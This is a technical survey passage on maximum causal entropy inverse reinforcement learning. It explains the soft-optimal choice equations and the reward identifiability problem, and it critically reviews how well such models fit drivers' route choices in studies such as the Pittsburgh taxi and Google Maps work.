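# How well maximum causal entropy models fit human behaviour

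## What a soft-optimal model predicts and how its fit is measured

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical statement of what someone wants, from a record of what that person did. The record is called a demonstration, even if the person didn't mean to teach anything. Engineers use the method for tasks that people can do more easily than describe, and driving is the usual example. A demonstration alone reveals little about what someone wants, because a driver who takes the ring road may like the ring road, dislike traffic lights or have missed a turning. The inference also needs a rule that connects reward to behaviour. The most popular rule, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is the maximum causal entropy model, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey set out in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle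 of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010).

The model predicts, roughly, that people usually do what is best for them and sometimes do something worse, and that the worse an action is, the less often they choose it. A person who behaves this way is soft-optimal. How closely real people match that description is an empirical question. Whether a model that predicts people's actions better also infers their goals better is a separate question, and there is already a mathematical reason to distinguish the two.

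### The three equations

A state is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. For a driver it might be the road segment the car is on. An action is a choice open in that state, such as a turn, and the dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action. The reward r(s,a) is a number attached to taking action a in state s, negative when the action costs time or effort. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. With a temperature τ that sets how random the choices are, the model reads:

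π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ )

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s,a ]

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp( Q(s,a) / τ )

The top line is the softmax choice rule, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its long-run value Q. The middle line, the soft Bellman equation, sets Q equal to the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state s′. The bottom line defines the soft value V of a state as a log-sum-exp, a smoothed maximum over the available actions. For a task with a fixed end, one solves the equations backwards from the last step, where Q is just the reward. This gives V at the last step, which is used to compute Q one step earlier, and so on to the start. Replacing the log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the textbook method for computing optimal behaviour. The soft-optimal person almost always takes the best action when τ is close to zero, and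 chooses almost uniformly at random when τ is very large.

The soft value of a state rises with the number of good options as well as with their quality. At temperature 1, a state with two equally good ways onward is worth log 2, or 0.69, more than a state with one. A closely related model lacks this property because it applies the softmax to the values of perfectly optimal behaviour, as if the person would make no more errors after the present step. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) illustrated the difference in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which divide only after the first choice. Soft-optimal drivers take each path a third of the time. Under the related model, half of the drivers take the path that stands alone and a quarter take each of the others, and the split changes for the return trip. Both rules go by similar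 names in the literature, so it helps to check which one a study fitted.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived the equations from an optimisation problem, not from psychology. They began with features, which are countable properties of behaviour such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and looked for a policy whose expected counts match those in the demonstrations. Many policies do this, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the counts. The multipliers that enforce the match are the weights of a reward function, and the resulting policy obeys the three equations. It also has the smallest worst-case prediction error of any forecaster given only the dynamics and the counts. This makes the model a cautious guess when little is known about a person, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

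"Causal" means that the entropy of each action is conditional only on the states and actions up to that moment, because a walker deciding whether to cross an icy bridge does not yet know whether they will slip. The 2008 version instead used the entropy of whole trajectories, which is equivalent when actions have certain outcomes but makes people look risk-seeking when outcomes are uncertain.

### The same rule in economics

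Economists had derived these choice probabilities decades earlier from different assumptions about how people choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, each action has a reward that the researcher can describe and a shock, which is a private bonus or penalty that only the person sees. The person makes no errors and always takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a type 1 extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with scale τ, averaging over them gives the softmax rule, and the expected value of the highest total equals the log-sum-exp.

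The same probabilities can be interpreted in two ways. Gleave and Toyer treat the worse actions as random mistakes. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, and treat the same actions as right for the person, for reasons the researcher did not observe. Choice frequencies cannot show which interpretation is correct, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help the person, because only mistakes call for correction.

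The economic version also makes explicit the assumption that shocks are drawn independently at each step. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational convenience. It fails, for example, when a commuter has a lasting, unobserved preference for one street.

Neither tradition can separate the size of the rewards from the temperature. Doubling both leaves every probability unchanged, because only their ratio enters the choice rule. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore follow the standard practice of setting the temperature to 1 and expressing rewards in the resulting units. The inverse of the temperature is often called the "rationality coefficient". Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*,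 for example, use this name for the weight on a single reward feature. The name can mislead, because the coefficients of two groups of people can be meaningfully compared only if something outside the model, such as the points in a game, fixes the scale of the reward.

### What the equations commit the modeller to

Taken as a description of people, the model makes several claims that data could contradict.

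A soft-optimal model predicts that large errors are less likely than small ones. The log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q values divided by the temperature. At temperature 1, an action one unit worse than the best is 0.37 times as likely as the best, and an action three units worse is 0.05 times as likely. Every action has a nonzero probability, so the model can be refuted only by how often actions occur, not by any single action.

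A soft-optimal policy depends only on the current state, so it can't account for habit, fatigue or other effects of past behaviour unless the state includes them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider the extreme case of adding the entire history to the state. They point out that the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the history, and that someone who does not yet know the reward cannot know which parts of the history are relevant to it. They limit the growth by considering only tasks that a person either completes or fails.

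Q accounts for the rest of the task, because it includes the value of the next state, which includes the value of the state after that, and so on to the end. When γ is near 1, a consequence forty junctions away affects a driver's choice almost as much as one at the next corner.

The model assumes that people have correct beliefs about what their actions will lead to. The soft Bellman equation averages over the real dynamics, and the modelled person is assumed to use the same dynamics when choosing. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust class it as a strong assumption. Without it, researchers can't tell from the record whether a walker who avoids a short cut dislikes it or wrongly thinks it is closed. When the goal is clear, researchers can assume it and infer people's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues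 assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred what they believe about the effect of serving to one side or the other.

Finally, the person in the model is neutral towards risk. The value of each possible next state is weighted only by its probability, so if the immediate rewards are equal, an action with equal chances of leading to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 is as appealing as one that always leads to a state worth 5. The model doesn't describe a person who overweights small probabilities.

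### Why a good fit can be empty

These claims have force only if the reward cannot bend to absorb a violation. Left unrestricted, it can absorb all of them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the point in general. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function V of the states whatever. At temperature 1, define

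r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s,a ].

Then π is soft-optimal for r. Substituting r into the soft Bellman equation, with V as the value of the next state, cancels the expectation and leaves Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). Because the action probabilities sum to one, the log-sum-exp of Q over actions is V(s), so V satisfies the soft Bellman equation. For γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so V is the soft value, and the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q − V) = π.

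The argument does not depend on how π was produced, so a person who plans two steps ahead, has the dynamics wrong, or chooses turns by flipping a biased coin is soft-optimal for some reward. Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k entries, while the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one free number per state, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes.

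Setting V to zero gives the simplest member of the family, r = log π. This reward fits perfectly because it only restates the behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, if the person is soft-optimal, it still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the environment where the person acted. This no longer holds in an environment with different dynamics.

Two rewards can fit the same behaviour exactly and still give different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose a person leaves home by road A nine times in ten and by road B otherwise, that A leads to a park and B to a market, and that discounting is negligible. One reward assigns log 0.9 to road A, log 0.1 to road B, and zero to both destinations. Another assigns log 9 to the park and zero to the market and both roads. Both produce the nine-to-one split exactly. Now suppose roadworks swap the exits,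 so that A leads to the market and B to the park. The first reward predicts that the person will still take A nine times in ten, while the second predicts B nine times in ten. No amount of data from before the roadworks could have favoured either forecast. Testing on held-out data, meaning behaviour that the researcher keeps back from fitting, guards against overfitting, but it cannot resolve this ambiguity if the data come from the same streets in the same arrangement.

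A test of the model therefore needs one of three things.

- **A restricted reward.** Ziebart, Maas and colleagues described a network of more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features, such as road type and kind of turn. A weighted sum of 22 features cannot reproduce an arbitrary policy on such a network, so a good fit says something.
- **A known reward.** If the experimenter sets the score, the model has at most a temperature left to adjust.
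- **Prediction in a new environment.** Cao and colleagues proved that a person's policies in two environments with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics, or different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant, provided the person is soft-optimal in both. If no single reward accounts for both policies, the model has failed.

A reward can restrict a model's predictions even when it isn't limited to a short list of features. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fits a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, by Rawat and Rust's figures. The same reward has to serve every destination, whereas a free policy would need a separate set of probabilities for each one. Changing the destination acts as a mild change of environment, so the fit to many destinations at once is informative.

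### Measures of fit and what to compare them with

The most natural measure of the model's fit is log loss, the average of −log π(a|s) over the actions people took. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Guessing uniformly among k actions gives a log loss of log k. If a person's choices are truly random, even a perfect forecaster does not reach zero, because the minimum is the entropy of the behaviour. Units differ between studies, since some average over single actions and others over whole routes. "Perplexity" usually means the exponential of log loss, but Ziebart and colleagues (2010) use it for the average log probability itself.

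Other measures use only the model's best guess. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the person took the action the model rated most probable. Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 compared the model's most probable path with the driven one and reported the share of distance the two had in common, along with the share of trips where this was at least 90 per cent. The Google Maps study counts exact matches and also measures overlap, which is the road segments common to both routes divided by the segments in either.

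These measures can disagree badly. The study fitted maximum entropy models to car trips with four kinds of reward:

| Reward | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Exact route | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.44 | 45.2% | 0.694 |
| Neural network | 3.73 | 45.4% | 0.686 |
| Sparse linear | 26.75 | 49.2% | 0.709 |
| Neural network plus sparse linear | 2.89 | 50.1% | 0.706 |

Each column ranks the four rewards differently. The lower two rows are very close in overlap but much further apart in log loss. The sparse linear reward predicts the right route more often than the linear one, but its log loss is six times as high. We would expect this from a model that is far too overconfident on the trips it gets wrong. Log loss grows without limit as the probability the model gave to the route taken falls towards zero, while accuracy counts every miss equally.

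Route match also can't show whether drivers' departures from the best route follow the softmax rule. On a road network where every action has a certain outcome, the model's most probable route is the one with the highest total reward, at any temperature, and a flawless planner with the same reward would choose the same route. A high match rate therefore supports the reward and the idea that drivers plan, but testing the softmax rule requires the probabilities the model assigns.

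Rollouts test how well a model reproduces whole trajectories, which single-step scores don't measure. The researcher starts the fitted policy where a person started, lets it run to the end and compares the resulting trajectories with real ones. Log loss scores each prediction at a state that a person reached, whereas in a rollout a small error leads to an unfamiliar state, where the next error may be larger. Policies that imitate people by mapping states directly to actions are especially vulnerable to this, and the Google Maps paper notes that their shortfall can grow with the square of the number of steps. The comparison is more informative when it uses quantities other than the fitted features, because fitting forces the model's average feature counts to equal those of its training data. If the number of left turns is a feature, for example, a rollout that reproduces its average in those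 trips shows only that the optimiser converged.

Each of these scores has to be compared with a baseline. The weakest baseline is uniform guessing, and a model that scores below it has learned something false. An imitation baseline predicts actions directly from states, with no reward and no planning. If it beats the soft-optimal model on held-out data, behaviour has regularities that the model's reward or choice rule cannot express. If it loses, especially when data are scarce or the destination is new, the planning assumption is improving the predictions. The 2010 paper made an early comparison of this sort in a car-repair task, where the maximum causal entropy model beat a predictor that used only past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. However, the mechanic was a simulation that added random noise to the value of each action and chose the highest, which is close to what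 the model assumes. The paper's helicopter and pursuit data were also simulated, so its results show that the method works when its premise is nearly true, but not how often the premise is true of people.

### Three routes to work

Suppose a commuter chooses among three routes that score 10, 11 and 13 on a combined scale of time and effort, where lower is better. At temperature 1, the model assigns them probabilities proportional to exp(−10), exp(−11) and exp(−13), or about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The model's average log loss is 0.71 nats per day if the commuter is soft-optimal, which is the entropy of those probabilities, and 0.35 if the commuter always takes the lowest-scoring route.

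Now suppose the commuter takes the route that costs 11 every day. The model's loss is −log 0.26, or 1.35 nats a day, which is worse than the 1.10 nats (log 3) from uniform guessing. Its top-1 accuracy is zero. Yet the commuter is perfectly predictable and gives up only one unit a day. An imitation baseline fitted to thirty days of trips, with one imaginary trip added to each route to avoid zero probabilities, gives the habitual route a probability of 31/33 and has a loss of 0.06 nats a day.

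Fitting the temperature reduces the loss only slightly, to 1.06 at the best value of about 4.3. Anyone who read this temperature as a measure of rationality would conclude that the commuter chooses almost at random. The shocks in the economic version explain the commuter's choices no better, because if they were drawn afresh each morning, ten such days in a row would occur about once in 700,000 tries.

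Allowing the reward to vary improves the fit. If the habitual route is given a hidden benefit of 5, perhaps for a pleasant view, its effective cost drops to 6, the model gives it probability 0.98, and the loss falls to 0.02. More days of the same commute will not show whether the benefit is real, but roadworks that add 6 to the route's cost would. If the benefit is real and the commuter is soft-optimal, the probability of the old route drops to 0.11 and the commuter mostly switches to the cheapest one. If the commuter was acting out of habit and keeps to the old route, the adjusted model's loss is 2.17 nats a day, which is higher than before the adjustment.

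## Records of the routes drivers choose

GPS traces show which roads drivers took on many trips, and where each trip began and ended, but researchers have to infer what the drivers were trading off. They usually assign a negative reward to each stretch of road and each turn, and assume that these rewards don't depend on the destination. Then they check how closely a soft-optimal driver with those rewards reproduces the real routes.

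### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The first large study of this kind used traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. Ziebart and colleagues cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and threw out roughly 30 per cent of them for being shorter than ten road segments, doubling back too much or having noisy GPS. They fitted the cost weights to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The 22 features counted the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with one or more lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind.

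The maximum entropy model had three main competitors. The simplest always predicted the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, treats drivers as optimal and finds penalties that give each driven route a lower total than any alternative by some margin. The third was the related model from the previous section, which applies the softmax to the values of perfectly optimal behaviour.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
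|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax over optimal values | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The fastest route already accounts for most of the shared distance, and learning adds about six percentage points. The last column separates the two probabilistic models more clearly. A gap of 1.06 nats means that the maximum entropy model typically gave the real route almost three times the probability that the other model did. Even so, its log probability of −6.85 corresponds to a probability of about one in a thousand, because a trip across a city has many variants that differ by a block or two. Ziebart and colleagues also spread the probability over a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which saved computation and limited cycles. The model therefore assigned no probability to the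 very poor routes that a softmax over the whole network would include.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, modelled the same drivers with a richer reward function. They added the time of day, the day of the week and live reports of accidents, congestion and closures. They also gave every road segment its own term in the reward, to capture anything the other features miss that makes a street attractive or unattractive, and used a penalty to keep these terms small. The shared distance rose to 82.6 per cent and the share of close matches to 61.0 per cent. The fastest route scored almost the same as before, so the test trips were probably no easier. But the researchers trained this model on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20, and it isn't clear from the two papers how much of the gain came from the extra data.

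They also predicted single turns at 55,725 junctions where the driver had a choice. Guessing was right 46.4 per cent of the time. The best Markov model, which counted how often drivers had made each turn at the same junction after the same last few segments, reached 86.2 per cent. The soft-optimal model reached 91.0 per cent without the traffic and time features and 93.2 per cent with them, and its log loss was 0.20 nats, compared with 0.32 for the Markov model.

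As the researchers divided the map into finer destination cells, the frequency table's accuracy fell from 85.8 per cent with a single cell to 59.3 per cent with four million, because hardly any cell had enough earlier trips to count. The soft-optimal model can use the exact destination because trips to all destinations help to estimate the same set of costs. This is decent evidence that drivers plan towards a destination with fairly stable costs, though a frequency table is a weak imitation baseline by later standards.

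The model can also run in reverse, to guess where a driver is going. If a driver has travelled from A to B, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of destination d as

P(d | A→B) ∝ P(d) exp( V_d(B) − V_d(A) )

where V_d is the soft value, at temperature 1, for a driver heading to d. Destinations gain probability when the driver has made good progress towards them. After a tenth of the trip the best guess was off by 6.7 km on average, compared with 7.7 km for Predestination, an earlier system that simply assumes people take time-efficient routes. At 60 per cent of the trip Predestination was slightly ahead (4.5 km against 4.7), and at 90 per cent it was behind again. Most of the information seems to come from the plain fact that people don't drive away from where they are going, which both systems exploit.

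Turn accuracy above 90 per cent also depends on giving the model the destination. Vogel, Ramachandran and colleagues (*Improving Hybrid Vehicle Fuel Efficiency Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2012) followed the taxi method closely with 12 drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but withheld the destination and fitted each driver separately. Their model predicted 65 per cent of turns correctly, compared with 39 per cent for random choice. The missing destination is not the only difference from the taxi study, because they had only about 145 trips per driver and 39 per cent of the destinations in the test trips were new.

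### How many noisy steps? The Google Maps study

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compares the taxi study's rival models on far more data, and treats them as settings of a single dial. The dial is a horizon H, the number of steps for which the modelled driver chooses noisily. For a given set of rewards, the method works like this:

1. A shortest-path search finds the best route to the destination from every road segment. The total reward of that route is the starting value V₀.
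2. The soft Bellman equation then runs H times: V_h(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s,a) + V_{h−1}(s′) ). Each pass replaces a perfect choice with a soft one for one more step.
3. The modelled driver makes H choices by the softmax rule and then follows the best route the rest of the way.
4. The rewards change so as to bring the model's use of each road closer to that of the real drivers, and the procedure starts again.

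With H = 0, the driver plans perfectly, as in maximum margin planning. With H = 1, the driver makes one noisy choice and expects to make no errors after it, which gives a softmax over optimal values. An unlimited H gives the full maximum entropy model.

The researchers compared the settings on 360,000 test trips by car in nine metropolitan areas. They tried the same four rewards as in the previous section. The sparse linear reward has a separate number for each road segment. The table gives the share of routes each combination predicted exactly, with the log loss in brackets.

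| Noisy steps in training | Linear | Neural | Sparse linear | Neural plus sparse linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| One | 45.2% (3.93) | 46.2% (3.62) | 49.0% (26.84) | 49.9% (2.97) |
| Intermediate | 45.5% (3.93) | 46.3% (3.59) | 49.3% (26.75) | 50.3% (2.88) |
| All | 45.2% (4.44) | 45.4% (3.73) | 49.2% (26.75) | 50.1% (2.89) |

With the richest reward, accuracy was 0.4988 for one noisy step, 0.5030 for the intermediate horizon and 0.5007 for the full horizon, a range of less than half a percentage point. Replacing the linear reward with the richest one raised accuracy by 4.6 to 4.9 points at each of these horizons, about ten times the effect of changing the horizon. Leaving out noise altogether also had a larger effect than changing the horizon, lowering accuracy by about three points with the richest reward.

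These accuracy figures measure how well the inferred rewards predict routes. For every model, the researchers found the single best route under the learned reward and compared it with the route the driver took. The horizon therefore affected the results only through training. Three quite different assumptions about how far ahead drivers' noise extends led to rewards that picked the route almost equally well.

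The researchers suggest that the intermediate horizon performed best because drivers consider all the routes within some distance and approximate beyond it. The evidence for this is thin, and laboratory experiments have tested limited planning much more directly. The difference from the full horizon has a p-value of 0.051, and the lead over the next-best method for mopeds and other two-wheelers has a p-value of 0.122. The paper calls both differences significant, although neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold. Its test probably overstates the p-values, however, because it ignores that all the methods were tested on the same trips. The intermediate setting was also the best of several that the researchers tried, which may exaggerate its advantage.

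On log loss, however, the full-horizon model did half a nat worse than the one-step model with the linear reward and a tenth of a nat worse with the neural reward. It did better only with the two rewards that have a number for every segment. A wrong choice rule should be easiest to detect with a restricted reward, since a flexible reward can hide the problem. On this evidence, the full-horizon maximum entropy model seems to describe drivers slightly worse than the simpler one-step model, which is the opposite of what the taxi study found.

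Loops might explain the disagreement. There are more routes of 101 segments than of 100, and if the penalty per segment is small enough, the growing number of long routes outweighs the lower probability of each one. A soft-optimal driver would then wander forever without arriving. The Google researchers proved that the full-horizon loss becomes infinite past a certain threshold, and they saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero. They managed the problem with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. The model can't cross this threshold if H is finite, and the taxi study limited cycles by considering only reasonable routes. So the half-nat deficit could reflect a difficult optimisation, or the model could be assigning too much probability to meandering routes.

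The sparse linear reward shows the same mismatch between log loss and accuracy at the two shorter horizons as at the full horizon, so the mismatch has little to do with how far ahead the driver is assumed to look.

### Trips that never reach the data set

All these results come from cleaned data. The Google researchers removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS quality or were unusually long, with help from people who had at least five years' experience of curating routing databases. They describe a significant effort to remove "noisy and sub-optimal routes". This filtering makes sense for recommending good routes, but it is a drawback for testing whether people are soft-optimal, because the model predicts exactly how rare large errors should be and the filter removes many of them. The 30 per cent discarded in the taxi study raises the same doubt.

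A bigger worry is that the trips were recorded while the app was giving directions. A driver who follows the suggested route shows mainly that they trust the app. If many did so, the data are partly the output of a route planner, which would make people look more like planners than they are and pull the inferred reward towards the way Google already scored routes. Training also pulled the reward in that direction, because every learned model started from Google's existing estimate of travel time plus hand-tuned penalties.

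The results don't separate the trips that followed the navigation app's suggestion from those that left it, so the accuracy figures apply to drivers and the app together. The fastest route matched 40.3 per cent of the trips exactly, and the version with penalties matched 42.7 per cent, but these figures don't measure how often drivers followed the app. The study used static travel times, whereas an app can steer drivers around current traffic, so a driver could have followed every instruction and still have missed the study's fastest route.

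### Routes that overlap

Transport researchers reached the same model through economics. In the recursive logit model, which Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström introduced in 2013, a driver chooses one road link at a time, with a random shock to the value of each link that only the driver observes. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes recursive logit as a special case of the dynamic discrete choice model, so on a road map it amounts to the soft-optimal model.

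Recursive logit is attractive because researchers don't have to list the possible routes, as Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) explain in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*. Older models treat each complete route as an option, but a real network has too many to enumerate, and researchers can't observe which ones a driver considered. A poorly chosen list biases the estimates. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) still describes recursive logit as especially influential among the models that work link by link.

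Recursive logit gives the same probabilities as an ordinary logit over every route in the network, so it has the same well-known defect. The ratio between the probabilities of two routes depends only on those two routes. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The three equally good paths from A to B in the previous section show why overlap between routes matters. Ziebart and colleagues wanted each path to get a third of the drivers, but many transport researchers would disagree. If the two paths that begin together don't divide until the last block, most people would see only two options, and we would expect about half of them to take the path that stands alone. Someone who likes the shared stretch for a reason the researcher never recorded likes it on both paths, but the logit treats the unexplained appeal of each path as unrelated. *Choice probabilities and correlations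 in closed-form route choice models* (2021) describes the need to deal with overlap as unanimously acknowledged. Nearly identical motions of a robot arm raise the same difficulty, and robotics researchers have proposed a correction for similarity.

*A perturbed utility route choice model* (Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen, 2021) gives a small example with four routes. One goes straight to the destination, and two others share their first half and then split. These three routes cost the same, and the fourth costs twice as much. The table shows the share of drivers predicted for each route by a logit model and by the model the paper proposes. It also shows the relative change in each share when the cost of the second half of one overlapping route rises by 10 per cent.

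| Route | Logit share | Proposed model's share | Change, logit | Change, proposed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate road | 33.1% | 42.4% | +6.4% | +4.7% |
| Overlapping route, unchanged | 33.1% | 28.8% | +6.4% | +18.7% |
| Overlapping route, made dearer | 33.1% | 28.8% | −12.9% | −25.7% |
| Road at twice the cost | 0.6% | 0% | +6.4% | 0% |

The logit model spreads the drivers who leave the more expensive route over the other routes in proportion to existing traffic, so even the bad road gains 6.4 per cent. It seems more plausible that most of these drivers would stay on the shared stretch and take the other branch, as the proposed model predicts.

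The simplest correction lowers the utility of routes that share links with others. In recursive logit, a "link size" term does this, and *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) compares it to the correction in older route-based models. In the small example, the older correction brings the starting shares close to those of the proposed model, but drivers who leave a route still spread over the others in proportion to their existing shares. Nested recursive logit also lets the size of the shocks vary from link to link, so the ratio between two routes' shares is no longer fixed. A discounted version gives less weight to more distant links.

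The proposed model in the table, called perturbed utility, changes the entropy term itself. As *Perturbed utility stochastic traffic assignment* (2023) notes, the ordinary logit is what results from maximising expected utility plus the Shannon entropy of the choice. Fosgerau and colleagues replaced this entropy with a penalty on each link. Their traveller spreads a single trip over the network as a set of flows x, each between 0 and 1, and maximises

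Σₑ lₑ ( uₑ xₑ − F(xₑ) ), with F(x) = (1 + x) log(1 + x) − x

where lₑ is the length of link e and uₑ its utility per unit of length, which is negative. The flow into each junction along the way has to equal the flow out. The penalty F grows faster than the flow, so it pays to spread out. Two routes that share a link add their flows on it, which makes them count partly as one. And because F is flat at zero, the flow on a sufficiently poor link is exactly zero.

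The model has matched aggregate data well. Fosgerau and colleagues fitted nine parameters to 1.3 million GPS trips around Copenhagen, and the predicted traffic on each road link accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in observed traffic. But errors on individual trips can cancel out in these totals, so they mainly test whether a model predicts which roads are busy.

A newer study by Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data*, tests the model on single trips. It uses 18,019 trips by 574 Danish drivers, which a phone app recorded automatically during the control periods of a road-pricing experiment. On held-out trips, 65 per cent of the predicted flow fell on the road links that the driver used. The model gave some flow to 81 per cent of those links and none to the rest.

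Because the model rules out silly routes, it gave zero probability to what those drivers did, and its log loss is infinite. Maximum likelihood estimation has the same problem. In a simulation, it failed in a quarter of the attempts with 200 trips and in every attempt with 10,000 or more, even though the model itself had generated the trips. The researchers therefore choose parameters that minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed link use. The infinite loss also means that log loss can't be used to decide whether perturbed utility or recursive logit describes drivers better. The small example can't be used either, because Fosgerau and colleagues had calibrated the logit there to match their own model's flows. Perturbed utility has the more believable pattern of substitution, but the Danish control periods, with the roads as they normally are, were not designed to show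 how people respond when one of two overlapping roads gets worse.

The Danish study includes an outside check on the inferred reward, which most route studies lack. The weights imply how many extra kilometres a driver would accept to save a minute. At 2.83 kroner per kilometre, this values time at about 220 kroner an hour, close to the drivers' estimated after-tax wage of 235. The implied value was 304 kroner for drivers with above-average incomes and 219 for the others, against estimated wages of 383 and 188. The wage estimates are rough and people needn't value their time at their wage, so this is only a plausibility check. Still, if the inferred reward merely restated the routes, there would be no reason to expect it to give a value close to a figure from outside the data.

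The same study gives an idea of how much drivers repeat their choices. When Fosgerau and colleagues allowed for correlation between trips by the same driver, the standard errors grew by a factor of 3.5 to 5.1, so the 18,019 trips gave about as much precision as 700 to 1,500 independent ones. Lasting tastes or habit would produce this correlation, but the fresh shocks on every trip that the logit assumes would not.

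### A neural reward in Shanghai

If the contents of the reward matter most, a more flexible reward should outperform the linear one in recursive logit. Zhao and Liang (2022) tested this in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, using taxi trips from part of Shanghai, a network of 712 links. They kept only trips of at least 15 links with a passenger on board, whose presence meant the trip had a definite destination. On shorter trips, about 80 per cent of drivers took the shortest path, and the models hardly differed. The choice of model seems to matter mainly when the trip is long enough to offer real alternatives.

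Zhao and Liang compared recursive logit with three neural methods on the 24,470 remaining trips. The first, an imitation baseline, is a network that predicts the next turn from the driver's position and destination. The second trains one network to generate routes and another to distinguish them from real ones. The third, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, also trains two such networks, but designs the second so that a reward can be recovered from it. All three predicted significantly better than recursive logit. The third did best on every measure, whether the researchers trained it on 100 trips or 10,000, and it also did best for destinations that weren't in the training data. The imitation baseline was unstable when data were scarce.

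The imitation baseline's inputs included the length of the shortest path to the destination and the number of turns along it, so a shortest-path search had already done much of the planning. The baseline's win over recursive logit is therefore weak evidence that drivers don't plan. Recursive logit more likely lost because its reward gives each link a fixed value that is linear in a few features. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning keeps the soft-optimal choice rule but drops that restriction on the reward.

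The improvement makes it harder to interpret the reward as a description of drivers' goals. Zhao and Liang let the reward of a turn depend on the destination, which can capture real changes in preference as a trip nears its end. But using a single reward for all destinations was one of the constraints that kept the model from being flexible enough to fit any behaviour. The results for new destinations show that the flexible reward predicts well in the same streets, but not that it represents what the drivers want.

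### Reasons that are not on the map

Much of what these models treat as noise may come from differences between drivers and their circumstances. Before fitting their taxi model, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No more than eight students agreed on a route in any situation, and fifteen changed their route with circumstances such as rush hour or snow. Each student may have had a definite choice in each situation, but a model with one set of preferences for the whole group would treat every student's choice as partly random. The taxi study also pooled data from drivers whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years.

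Missing features have the same effect. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, allow both that people act on information the observer lacks and that their choices are partly random. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, like the economists, attribute all the apparent randomness to features known only to the driver. They prove that the maximum entropy model is a special case of theirs, so neither route records nor other choice frequencies can distinguish the two explanations.

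*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a road in Nottingham that Google's map marked as private, and so penalized heavily, because it had a gate across it. The gate is never closed, and drivers went through. A model without a separate parameter for that segment has to treat their choice as a serious mistake. The paper's model had one and learned a large positive reward for the segment, as if people enjoyed driving there. The researchers could tell that both interpretations were wrong because they found out that the gate was always open. If some drivers had avoided the road because they falsely believed the gate was locked, their routes would have looked the same as those of people who disliked the road.

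## Recorded movements of pedestrians and vehicles

A driver chooses a turn every few blocks, but anyone in motion also adjusts speed, heading and distance from others several times a second. A soft-optimal model of these adjustments needs a larger state than a model of turns. If the state contains only a walker's position and destination, the model predicts the same next step regardless of how fast or from which direction the walker arrived. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues note in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* that accurate models of both pedestrians and taxi drivers need variables such as momentum. Adding these variables greatly increases the number of states. With 100 values per dimension, a position on the ground takes 10,000 states, and adding velocity raises that to 100 million. Researchers therefore either leave momentum out or don't solve the soft Bellman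 equation exactly, and both choices affect how well the model appears to fit.

### Walkers on camera

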